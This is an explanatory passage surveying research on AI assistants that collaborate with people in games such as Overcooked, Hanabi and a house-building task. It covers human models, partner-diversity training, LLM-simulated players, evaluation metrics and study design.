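Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for the house-building game, all of which could see the blueprint. Two maximise reward, one using PPO with a setting that makes it roughly a Boltzmann model and the other using AlphaZero. Three are *behaviour clones*, networks that learn from recordings to predict a person's next move. One clone learned from people building alone, one from people building with a human helper, and one from both. The last three each add search to one of the clones, using a method called piKL.

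To measure how well a model predicts people, the researchers used *cross entropy*:

cross entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log P(the move the person actually made)

The sum runs over N recorded moves. If a model gave two moves probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, its cross entropy would be (0.69 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.50, using natural logarithms. Lower is better. The table shows each model's cross entropy on the moves of people building alone, and how much of the house the model completed by itself. The clone and piKL rows are for the versions that used all the recordings.

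| Human model | Cross entropy | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward maximisers build much faster than people and predict their actions badly. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 12,000 ways to place or break a block would have a cross entropy of about 9.4. The PPO model does worse than that because it gives almost no probability to many actions that people take.

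The clone is the best predictor of single moves, typically giving the person's actual move a probability of about 15%, but it builds far too slowly. Cross entropy measures its predictions one move at a time, always from a situation that a person reached. When the clone plays by itself, a small mistake can lead to a situation unlike any in the recordings, where it predicts less well and makes more mistakes. If it got into such a situation once every 50 moves on average and then needed 50 moves to recover, it would waste half the game despite a 98% success rate in familiar situations.

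piKL reduces this problem by looking ahead. It runs the same kind of search as AssistanceZero, but with the clone's predictions as the starting policy and the true blueprint as the source of reward. It therefore favours moves that a person might make and that also help finish the house. A constant, c, sets the balance:

| c | Cross entropy | House completed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 60% |
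| 30 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 36% |

Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 partly because it matched people's building speed, so that match is not independent evidence that piKL plans as people do.

They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with piKL models were the most helpful overall, and those trained with the two reward maximisers were the least. A good human model for this purpose has to play a whole game like a person as well as predict single moves.

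The clone's training data came from 18 recorded games by five people. The person built alone in half of the games and had help from an experienced player in the other half. Because the data was so limited, the researchers also trained the clone on altered copies of the recordings and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. Cross entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.41 when they left out the altered copies, and to 2.56 when they instead left all parts of the network on.

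Giving the clone a memory of earlier moves lowered its cross entropy from 2.13 to 1.89, even though the formal model assumes that the human's move depends only on the state and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory lets one network represent players of different skill levels. But five people can provide only a few examples of how players differ.

### Training with a variety of partners

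Other researchers avoid human recordings and try to train the agent to work with any partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained a population of self-play agents and saved versions from different stages of training, so that the population included beginners as well as experts. They then trained a new agent as a best response to the whole population.

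In the passage example, if half the partners step left and half step right, an agent that always steps left gets past half the time. An agent that waits to see which way its partner steps can get past every time, so training rewards watching the partner. People strongly preferred the FCP agent to all the others in the study.

Later methods were designed to produce more varied partners. MEP rewards the population for acting in varied ways, and GAMMA learns to generate new partners. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), searches for partners whose habits clash with one another. In Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent was the only one with which people scored significantly higher than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human (p = 0.045).

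Training with varied simulated partners doesn't help if they leave out a difference that matters. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every efficient simulated partner cooks onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) spoils it. The paper's method, hidden-utility self-play, gives simulated partners hidden preferences that differ from the game's score.

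Kang and colleagues vary their simulated partners by blocking parts of the game. The partners lose points for coming close to a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular part of the kitchen, so they have to find another way to cook. Blocking something essential would make a partner useless, so the program estimates ΔV, the amount each block would lower the score. By the end of training, it chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−ΔV). A block that lowers the estimated score by 3 is about 20 times less likely to be chosen than one that makes no difference. In Coordination Ring, the resulting agents scored 316 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 166 for FCP.

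Training with varied partners can still produce an agent that performs only adequately with each of them. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) therefore reward simulated teams for moves that make an important follow-up by a teammate more likely. If passing an onion across the counter raises the probability of the follow-up from 0.2 to 0.7, the bonus is 0.5. They then train the final agent to recognise which simulated team the current game resembles, and reward it for moving play towards the patterns of stronger teams.

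Real people also adapt to the assistant. Biswas and colleagues argue that simulated partners typically don't, and train theirs in stages. In the three-salad kitchen, a first group of partners learned to adapt to cooks with fixed recipes by waiting to see which salad the other cook was making. The researchers then froze these partners and trained the final agent with them. Because its partners waited, the agent learned to go first, and it committed to a salad before its partner in 79.6% of games.

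Freezing the partners keeps them and the agent from developing conventions that work only between them. Agents trained jointly with their partners succeeded every time with those partners but only 18.75% of the time with new ones. For agents trained in stages, the drop was between 5 and 28 percentage points. Five existing methods also did better with adaptive partners when Biswas and colleagues retrained them in stages, so the benefit didn't depend on one network design.

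### Varying the kitchen as well

An agent that always trains in the same kitchen can memorise routes that work only there. Cross-environment cooperation, a 2025 method, trains an agent with copies of itself across many computer-generated kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined this with varied partners. They trained six self-play agents across many kitchens, then trained a final agent, also across many kitchens, with those six and their earlier versions as partners.

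The final agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which required anticipating its partner because that state depends on what both cooks do. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered its scores with unfamiliar agents. The researchers could also estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, expecting the partner to finish that soup. With a beginner, it more often walked to a fuller pot and completed the soup itself.

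The partners in this study were no more varied than those of older methods. On a measure of how much partners' choices differed in the same situation, they averaged 0.30 across five kitchens, compared with 0.31 for FCP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Greater variety therefore can't explain why the new agent did better. Training across kitchens and the prediction task are more likely explanations.

### Results with people in 2026

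| Training method | Participants | Kitchens | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking (Kang and colleagues) | 40 | Five standard kitchens | Highest score in all five (p < 0.001) and fewest collisions per delivery |
| Team steering (Sheng and Paleja) | 10 playing alone with the agent, 20 in pairs with it | Forced Coordination, Pipeline, Asymmetric Advantages | One person, Pipeline: 251 points, against 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. Two people, Forced Coordination: 479, against 435 and 423 |
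| Training in stages (Biswas and colleagues) | 25 | Three-salad kitchen | 79.6% of salads delivered, against 52.0% with the strongest rival (p = 0.024) |
| Varied partners and kitchens (Zhang and colleagues) | 73 | Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring | Significantly higher average score than five rivals |

Zhang and colleagues gave their agent the hardest test, because it had never trained in the two kitchens where people played. Four of the five agents it was compared with had trained specifically for those kitchens. Participants rated Zhang and colleagues' agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

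Training in stages had a moderate effect, with an average gain of 0.48 times the standard deviation of the differences between each participant's two results. Teams with the agent trained this way also improved over the five games of a round, while teams with the comparison agent did not.

The evidence for team steering is more limited. Sheng and Paleja report significant gains, ranging from 10% to 45%, in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. Their game advanced only after everyone had chosen a move, so players were under no time pressure. Participants still trusted human teammates more than any of the agents.

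Nobody has compared these four methods with one another, and each performed best in its own designers' experiment. Comparisons with older methods don't establish a ranking either. In Kang and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar agents, cross-environment cooperation scored 52 in Counter Circuit, about half of FCP's 107, but it scored slightly higher than FCP in Coordination Ring.

Many studies don't test with people. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), for example, reports results only with simulated partners and behaviour clones. Zhang and colleagues used clones based on the recordings of 86 games across five kitchens that Carroll and colleagues released. In both the state-blocking study and the study with varied kitchens, the agent that did best with clones also did best with people. Clones therefore seem useful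 for choosing which agents to test with people, but they can't show how people will react to an assistant unlike any partner in the recordings.

### Language models as simulated players

A language model can play the part of a person without any recordings of the game. *CollabBench* (2026) uses this to create players with different personalities for Overcooked and a version of Watch-And-Help in which players can send messages. It starts with the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and has several language models play with different levels of each trait. It then groups similar stretches of play, and a model turns each group into a player profile. One profile describes an anxious player who hesitates and sends many messages. Finally, a language-model judge removes profiles whose players think or act out of character.

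These players were harder to work with than standard ones. Teams with them needed 9.3% more steps for household chores and scored 23.1% less in Overcooked. The researchers then trained a small language model with these players, rewarding it for finishing the task and for messages and actions that a judge considered helpful, trustworthy and empathetic. After training, the steps needed for chores fell from 84.5 to 71.6 when the model played one role and from 90.0 to 63.7 when it played the other. However, the training profiles for these chores were slightly altered versions of the test profiles, so the result shows little about how well the model would work with unfamiliar personalities.

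A study with 15 people provides better evidence. Participants finished in fewer steps with the trained model than with the untrained one. They were also faster with a version rewarded only for finishing the task, and found it efficient but cold. In simulation, that version gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone.

To check that the simulated players were realistic, the designers compared the players' behaviour with their profiles, had experts review them and looked at whether the scores made sense. For example, players who communicated and divided up the work did better than those who hesitated or avoided communication. When a different language model played the same profiles, its scores correlated with the original scores at 0.82, so the results don't depend heavily on the choice of model. However, two models can produce similar scores without either playing like a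 person.

Direct comparisons with people are less reassuring. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared language models with people in a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several models more than 80%. Every model differed from people, whether partners changed or stayed the same. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such studies, also finds that language models are generally fairer and more cooperative than people, but lists results where they were worse at coordinating.

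A simulated human that is too accommodating could hide an assistant's faults, for example by moving aside when the assistant blocks the way or following it when it has chosen the wrong task. The Prisoner's Dilemma can't show how often this would happen in a game with a shared score, because nobody in such a game gains by betrayal. But in the earlier household study, people stopped listening to an assistant that mentioned random objects, which shows that real partners can be less forgiving than simulated ones.

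Using a more capable model may not produce better simulated partners. According to the literature summary in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models can resemble people on average, but become more predictable as they become more capable. A predictable model would be a poor source of varied partners. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) argues for using models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, because that training makes them less representative of people.

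Sheng and Paleja tested agents in Overcooked with both simulated and real partners. GPT-5-mini played agreeable, extraverted and neurotic partners. Sheng and Paleja's own agent did best with these, averaging 187 points, followed by GAMMA with 159 and MEP with 134. With one real person in the Pipeline kitchen, their agent again came first, but MEP did better than GAMMA. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated scores are averages over several kitchens and team sizes. Still, the results suggest that tests with language-model partners can identify a strong agent without ranking the others correctly.

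### When the goal is hidden too

In most of this research, the assistant already knows the goal and has to learn only how its partner likes to work. The results therefore don't show whether an assistant can adapt to an unfamiliar partner while working out what that partner wants.

Some habits the agents learn could be harmful in an assistance game. Going first works in the three-salad kitchen because any salad is acceptable, but if the person wanted a particular one, it would push them towards the assistant's choice. In a variant where some partners could make only certain salads, the agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how its partner responded before committing to a salad. That is closer to what an agent needs to do when the goal is hidden, and Biswas and colleagues plan to study hidden goals next.

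The house-building study has the opposite gap. Its assistant had to infer the goal, but it trained with a single human model based on five people. When the goal is hidden, differences between people cause an extra problem, because an unexpected move may reflect an unusual goal or an unusual habit.

In the opening example, a second block on top raises the probability of the tower from 0.5 to 0.75, because tower builders place it nine times in ten and bungalow builders only three times in ten. Now suppose that half of all people habitually stack blocks early, doing so nine times in ten whatever they are building. The average probability that a bungalow builder stacks is then (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.6. The tower's probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and the expected reward for placing a tower block falls from 0.5 points to 0.2. An assistant trained only with people who don't have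 this habit would still act as if placing the block were worth 0.5 points.

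## Measuring how well the team performs

A team can finish early because the assistant guessed the goal, because it moves faster than a person, or because the person learned to work around it. Finishing time doesn't distinguish between these cases, so researchers record several measures of each game, any of which can mislead by itself.

| Measure | What it records | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
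| Team score | Points the two players earn together | A strong assistant can raise it while ignoring the human |
| Share of the goal completed | How much of the house or list is finished | People who nearly finish alone leave little room for improvement |
| Human actions saved | How many fewer moves the human makes | Someone who waits or gives up also makes fewer moves |
| Speedup | Steps needed alone compared with steps needed together | It ignores any mess the assistant makes |
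| Accuracy of the inferred goal | How closely the assistant's guess matches the true goal | A correct guess may come too late to help |
| Time until the goal is identified | When the assistant settles on the right goal | Games in which it never does can drop out of the average |
| Collisions | How often the players get in each other's way | An assistant that stands in a corner never collides |
| Ratings | How helpful or trustworthy people find the assistant | Winning, or knowing that the partner is a program, can change them |

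In the household game, Puig and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the guess that is right (precision) with the share of the true goal that the guess covers (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the goal is to put six objects on a table and the assistant's guess lists four, three of them correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6. F1 penalises a missing fork and an extra fork equally, even though they affect the team differently. If the assistant overlooks a fork, the human fetches it, whereas if the assistant fetches an extra one, someone may have to put it back.

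Puig and colleagues also counted unnecessary changes to the apartment. Their assistant normally returned objects it no longer predicted the person would need. When it did not return them, the speedup fell only marginally, but unnecessary changes rose by 11.2%.

The average time taken to identify the goal depends on how failures are counted. Suppose one assistant identifies the goal at step 10 in half of its games and never in the other half, while a second always does so at step 20. An average over only the successful games favours the first assistant, at 10 steps against 20. If games last 100 steps and each failure counts as 100, the averages are 55 and 20, which favours the second.

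### Why score and inference can disagree

An assistant can score well without knowing the goal if much of the useful work is the same under every goal. In a game with several acceptable outcomes, an assistant that acts first can also appear to have inferred the goal, because its partner then follows its lead.

An assistant can also infer the goal correctly and still help little. It may identify the whole goal only when the human has almost finished, or identify it at once but then block the doorway. In the household game, the most helpful assistant was also the most accurate early on, when much of the task remained. Measuring accuracy only at the end of a game would not show this advantage.

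### What to compare the score with

A score of 115 means nothing until the reader knows what the players could have done otherwise. Five comparisons answer different questions:

- **The human alone** shows whether the assistant helps at all.
- **The AI alone** shows whether the human adds anything. In a hidden-goal game, this is possible only if the researchers reveal the goal to the AI.
- **A human helper** who doesn't know the goal shows what a capable person could do in the assistant's place.
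- **An oracle assistant**, which knows the true goal, shows roughly how much help was possible.
- **The same assistant without inference**, for example with a random goal or a belief that never changes, shows how much of the help depends on inference.

In a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, the first two comparisons aren't available.

Suppose a human alone earns 100 points, an AI alone earns 120, and the two together earn 115. A study that reported only the team's 15% improvement over the human would make the assistant look successful, even though the AI would score more by playing alone. But letting the AI play alone may not be possible when the goal is hidden. The AI earned its 120 points after someone told it the goal, and outside the experiment the person would first have to explain what they want.

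A second invented example shows that the share of the possible gain an assistant captures depends on which value means no help. Suppose a study reports speedup as a plain ratio, so 1 means no help, and the assistant achieves 1.20 and the oracle 1.29. The assistant has captured (1.20 − 1) / (1.29 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.29, or 69% of the possible gain. Puig and colleagues subtract 1 from the ratio, so 0 means no help. Their oracle did reach 1.29 on that scale, and an assistant with 1.20 would have captured 1.20 / 1.29, or 93%.

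Measuring from a baseline of zero moves saved may overstate what an assistant's inference contributes. In the 49-room game of Fern and colleagues, the better assistant saved 55% of the moves and the oracle saved 78%, so the assistant achieved 71% of the possible savings. But opening doors at random saved 25%. Measured from that baseline, the assistant achieved (55 − 25) / (78 − 25), or 57%, which is a better estimate of its inference's contribution. Assistance regret is a related measure that compares the team with the best fixed pair of policies, which researchers can rarely calculate for real people.

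### The same cook at two speeds

*Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tested how much an agent's speed matters in Overcooked. Everyone knew the goal, so the game required coordination but no goal inference. In one study, an agent trained by self-play acted on every frame of the game. In the other, the same agent paused between actions for as long as people typically do. Participants came from an online marketplace, played 20 rounds and earned 20 cents for every soup the team delivered. The analysis covered 62 pairs of people, 91 people paired with the fast agent, and 85 paired with the slowed one.

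The researchers divided the number of deliveries made by mixed teams by the number made by the better unmixed team, either two people or two copies of the agent. A ratio above 1 would mean that pairing people with the agent led to more deliveries than either alternative.

| | Fast agent | Slowed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team's deliveries divided by the better unmixed team's | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Mixed team compared with two people | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p = 0.04) |
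| Mixed team compared with two agents | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p = 0.03) |
| Who did the work | People did more of every task | The agent concentrated on onions, people on plating and delivery |

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 is not by itself evidence of a large improvement, because slowing the agent also reduced what two agents could deliver together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people deliver 4 soups and two fast agents deliver 20. A mixed team that delivers 2.6 soups gets a ratio of 0.13. If two slowed agents deliver only 4, a mixed team needs just 3 soups for a ratio of 0.75. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds did not improve the team's overall performance but did lead to a clearer division of labour. Their measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39 (p < 0.001).

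The fast agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so its training had not included pauses like a person's. It handled slow partners badly, but an agent trained at many speeds might do better. The human baseline is also somewhat uncertain because the researchers excluded 102 of the 226 people recruited for human pairs, but only 10 of 101 and 24 of 109 in the two mixed groups. Reasons included missing data and never doing basic tasks such as putting an onion in the pot. If the excluded pairs were weaker players, removing them favoured the human teams, and even a small bias could matter when p is 0.04.

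A game that waits for every player, like the one Sheng and Paleja used, removes the advantage of speed. That makes coordination easier to study, but we can learn little from it about how teams perform in a kitchen game played in real time.

### Scores and ratings in Hanabi

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer the partners with whom they score well. The study used 241 people and eight Hanabi programs, one of which played at random. Each person played four games with one program and four with another. The software assigned the programs and their order at random, and participants knew them only as the first and second bot. The first game with each was practice and didn't count.

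After each set of games, participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions". The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating of up to 35 points. They paid participants a dollar for every point of their average score, which gave them good reason to try to score well.

The correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when the random program was excluded. At 0.20, score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Teams that scored ten points higher, out of a possible 25, tended to be rated about two points higher.

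Several measures from games without any people predicted the ratings as well or better. One was how often a program discarded a card when it had enough information to tell that the card was playable. Participants could also press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the program played a card, the program had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. Such plays were rare overall, so people seem to remember obvious blunders.

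The size of that effect is less certain. Siu and colleagues calculate that a program's rating would fall by nine points if the share of its turns spent on bad discards rose by one percentage point. But apart from the random program, none made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its turns, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. With only seven non-random programs, it is also hard to tell which of their many differences mattered.

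People may still have cared about results despite the low correlation, which compares individual ratings with scores from three games, where luck in the cards affects the score. On average, three agents trained to rely on information in the game instead of private conventions received some of the highest ratings, and people also scored more with them than with two agents called Other-Play and Any-Play. Those two had done best when the researchers paired all the programs with one another, averaging 16.4 and 16.1 points, compared with 12.5 to 14.8 for the three that people preferred.

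Many studies test with unfamiliar programs in place of people, but the results may be misleading. Without the random program, scores from such tests had no significant correlation with the ratings (r = 0.05). *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (October 2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether rankings from these tests hold with real partners. In its planned study, 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent, and each person's results will be compared with their own baseline.

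### A partner that gives way

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found a clearer conflict between performance and preference. In their game, a person and an AI agent move around a circle and catch targets worth up to 15 points. The two share a team score, but the screen also shows how many points each has caught. One version has at most 5 targets available at a time, and the other has at most 15.

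The basic agent plans the best sequence of up to three catches without taking the human into account. The other four don't pursue a target once the human has clicked on it. Each of 287 people played three-minute rounds with two of the five agents, in both versions of the game, and said which agent they preferred. The researchers balanced the order and gave the agents new colours in the second half so that people would judge them afresh.

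| Agent | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the human | 20% | 23% |
| Leaves the human's target alone | 65% | 62% |
| Also stays in the other half of the circle | 49% | 68% |
| Also pauses as long as the human does between catches | 50% | 54% |
| Also goes for the least valuable targets first | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, teams scored highest with the agent that ignored the human and slightly lower with the agent whose only accommodation was to avoid the human's target. With many targets, teams scored slightly higher with the agent that avoided the human's target, but the difference was not significant. Avoiding the human's target therefore lowered the team's score very little, and it made the agent about three times as likely to be chosen.

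When there were few targets, people even liked the agent that collected the least valuable ones, although their teams scored lower with it than with the agent that ignored the human. Neither the human's points nor the agent's predicted which agent people would choose. People preferred agents whose points were close to their own, and they disliked being behind the agent more than being ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that took targets they were already chasing.

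Participants received a flat five dollars, so a lower team score didn't reduce their pay. The Hanabi players had money at stake, and the programs they liked best were also ones they scored well with. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the payments, but a study of preferences should report how the score affected players' pay.

A statistical model based on the players' scores and other records of play correctly predicted 62% of people's choices between agents. A model based on questionnaire ratings predicted 81% to 84%. The questionnaire model's higher accuracy is less impressive because people had filled in the questionnaire just before choosing, and someone who has called one agent the better teammate will probably pick it.

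The agents in this game didn't have to infer anything, because the human's click showed them what the human was after. Comparing the first two agents shows that perfect knowledge of that intention added almost nothing to the team's score but made a large difference to the people playing. An experimenter who looked only at the score would conclude that inferring the human's next target was useless.

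### What people rate when they rate a partner

Ratings can also reflect whether the team happened to win. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won a game with an AI teammate gave it an average trust rating of 3.36, compared with 2.44 for those who drew or lost. The study covered only 21 games, and a better partner may have caused both the win and the trust. Asking for ratings before the result is known would help separate the effect of winning from the effect of having a better partner.

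What people know about their partner may also affect how they rate the team. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents rating scales based on data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, participants played two games of Hanabi, learned whether their partner had been a person or a program, and then filled in the questionnaire. This knowledge came too late to affect their play, but it could have affected their ratings. In the Minecraft study of AssistanceZero, by contrast, participants rated all their partners without knowing which was which.

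A combined rating can also hide differences. Sheng and Paleja averaged fluency, trust, satisfaction and balance of work into one score. An assistant that people trust but that leaves them nothing to do could get the same score as one that shares the work but makes them nervous.

### Evidence from other human-AI teams

The largest body of evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from tasks very different from these games. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together.

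On average, the combination beat the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the human and the AI alone. The numbers 100, 120 and 115 in the invented example show the same pattern. The result depended strongly on which was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, it fell 0.54 short of the AI.

In one of the included studies, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

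In more than 95% of these systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, whereas in cooking and building games both partners act. The AI also didn't have to infer what the person wanted. In bird classification, for example, the correct species doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The analysis left out tasks that one partner can't do alone, which excludes most hidden-goal games unless someone tells the AI the goal. The average of −0.23 therefore doesn't predict how well teams will do in assistance games. The analysis is more useful for showing that a team can look much better when compared with the human alone than with the better partner.

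Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They argued that most of the studies gave people no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. The typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the right answer. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback.

| What participants received | Combination compared with the better partner | 95% credible interval |
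|---|---|---|
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Max Planck Neuroscience's press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) reports that teams with both feedback and explanations tended to outperform the better partner, but the interval for that group includes zero and is based on only 24 results. No experiment in the set directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Both the paper and the press release note this limitation.

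Many of the games already provide feedback. For example, a player who can see the house plan knows at once whether the assistant's block is right, and learns over several minutes what the assistant gets wrong. If Berger and colleagues are right, short tests with a new assistant underestimate how well the team will eventually do. Reporting results for each game separately, rather than averaging over all games, would show this.

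### Practice, order and participants

People also get better at the game with practice. Suppose someone needs 100 steps for a chore the first time and 90 the second, because they have learned where the plates are. If everyone plays alone first and with the assistant second, a useless assistant will appear to provide a speedup of 100 / 90 − 1 = 0.11.

Playing alone last causes the opposite error, and losing the AI's help may also make people play worse. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. If something similar happens in games, a round alone after a round with help will make the human baseline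 too low.

Balancing the order removes such effects only if they are equally strong in both directions. It is safer to have everyone play alone at the beginning and again at the end, with different goals of similar difficulty. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends a similar check for programming, in which people solve problems unaided before and after the session with the AI. It also suggests recording how often people accept good suggestions and override bad ones, which measures well-placed trust more directly than a questionnaire does.

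Small samples limit what any of these comparisons can show. When the same people try two assistants, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting depends on the number of participants. Here it is measured in standard deviations of the difference between each person's two results, at the usual 5% significance level:

| Participants | Smallest difference likely to be detected |
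|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.28 |

With only five people, as in the La Boca study, only a very large difference would show up reliably, so a result of "no significant difference" is almost uninformative.

Participants' skill can matter as much as their number. Of the 241 Hanabi players, the researchers classed 93 as proficient or expert based on self-rated familiarity with the game, and slightly more were complete beginners. Experts may expect a partner to follow the usual conventions, which beginners don't know, so an average over both groups may describe neither. Skilled players also raise the human baseline, leaving less for the assistant to improve. Screening has a similar effect if it removes people who struggle with the controls. Studies should report results by skill level and the number of people excluded from each group.

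Even careful studies are hard to compare because each uses its own game. Li and Harpstead (2025) point out in *Toward a Framework for Characterizing Teaming Difficulties in Cooperative Video Games* that the field has no consistent way to describe what makes a task hard for a team. They propose nine dimensions as a start.

### A protocol that separates inference from coordination

A study can separate the two skills by varying who the helper is and whether the helper knows the goal. One helper is the assistant and the other is a person. Each plays some games with the goal hidden and others with the goal on screen. These scores are invented:

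| Helper | Goal hidden from the helper | Helper knows the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 130 | 150 |
| Second person | 140 | 165 |

The assistant scores 15 points less than the human helper when both know the goal, and 10 points less when the goal is hidden. Hiding the goal lowers the assistant's score by 20 points and the human helper's by 25, so worse inference does not explain the gap. The assistant's designers should therefore work on how it moves, shares tasks and keeps out of the way.

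Three more conditions help explain the team's score: the participant alone, the participant with an assistant whose belief about the goal never changes, and the assistant alone with the goal on screen. Suppose the participant scores 100 alone and 110 with the fixed-belief assistant. The first 10 points of help then require no inference. Inference adds another 20, half of the 40 points that separate the fixed belief from full knowledge. The last condition needs no participants. If the assistant scores 120 alone, more than the participant does, the problem is unlikely to be the assistant's skill at the task.

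Researchers should also record the assistant's belief about the goal at every step of the hidden-goal games. They can then see when it identified the goal and run other inference methods on the same recordings. The recordings can't show how the person would have reacted to a different assistant, so the most promising methods still need new games. To learn whether early guesses help, researchers could add an assistant that waits until the step where the ordinary one usually works out the goal, and is then told the true goal. If the waiting assistant scores more than 130, the early guesses did more harm than good.

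Participants should get a practice round, play the conditions in a balanced order with a new goal each time, and rate each partner before learning what it was. If the difference between a participant's results in two conditions typically varies by 20 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 34 people. Detecting the 5-point difference between the two losses, 20 for the assistant and 25 for the person, would take about 250 people because it compares two differences, each with its own noise.
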